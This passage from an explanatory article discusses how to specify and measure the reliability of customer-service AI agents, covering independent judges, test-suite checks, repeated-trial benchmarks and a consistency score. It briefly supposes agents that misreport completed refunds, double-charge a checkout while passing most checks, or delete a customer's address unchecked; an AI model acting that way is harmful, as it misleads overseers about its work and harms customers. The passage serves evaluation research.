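so a second copy that reviews the first one's refunds would catch almost nothing. Using a different model as the second agent reduced the overlap significantly. Once the models differed, it made no significant difference whether they came from different companies.

A contract also has to define success without prescribing one exact output. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) specifies a class of acceptable outcomes, such as a valid resolution, a justified decision not to answer, or a handoff to someone else. *Bounded Loops* (2026) adds that developers can assume nothing about such an agent, so the contract has to be a postcondition judged by a party the agent cannot reach. For example, the agent's own report that it has paid a refund would not satisfy the contract.

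### Tests as the specification

A test suite can serve as such a judge. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) contains 555 customer-service and business tasks, each with a simulated customer, a database and its own list of checks. The checks cover which tools the agent called, with what arguments and in what order, what it told the customer, and what changed in the database. An agent passes a task only if it passes every check. Sixteen systems each passed between 64 and 84 per cent of the tasks.

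Combining checks helps because a single check can miss errors. In one session, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The checks on its reply, its actions and their order all passed, and only the database check showed that the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

The results also show the difference between permissions and obligations. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems respected the prohibitions in 91.2 per cent of trials but passed the whole task in only 66.8 per cent. An agent that did nothing would have respected every prohibition. However, a test suite used as a specification covers only the situations and effects that its writers included. If no check covers the customer's address, an agent that deletes it can still pass.

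### Succeeding every time

A shop needs its agent to handle the same kind of request correctly day after day. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is

*0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43*

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure such runs directly by repeating each task. One of them, *E-Bench* (2026), tests multi-step tool use in real products. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents another, Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks, and repeats each task 20 times. The last column below shows the results expected if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success.

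| Benchmark | Model | Average success | Attempts per task | Tasks passed every time | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 3 | 78.2% | 62.6% |
| E-Bench | Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 3 | 58.8% | 40.2% |
| Thinkingbox | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Thinkingbox | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | 0.002% |

All three models' failures cluster in particular tasks, so each model passes far more tasks on every attempt than it would if its failures were spread randomly. Claude Opus 5 passes nearly half of the Thinkingbox tasks on every attempt and averages about 36 per cent on the others. A company could use such results to decide which tasks to give the agent, if its own requests resemble the tested ones. Some of the variation may also come from the simulated customers, whose replies can differ between attempts.

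Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success. If an agent passes a task in a share *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

*(2p − 1)²*

and the overall score is the average over tasks. An agent that passes every task 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64. One that always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth scores 1, with the same average success. So does an agent that always fails, which means that the score is useful only alongside the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with measures of robustness and predictability, and found that reliability had improved only slightly across 15 models released over two years, although accuracy had risen.

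Retrying helps most when an agent does not fail the same tasks every time. The small model Qwen3.8-27B averages 51.7 per cent on Thinkingbox. Over 20 attempts, it passes 89.4 per cent of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9 per cent every time. The test software resets the database before each attempt, but in the shop a failed attempt may already have paid the wrong customer, and retrying does not recover the money.
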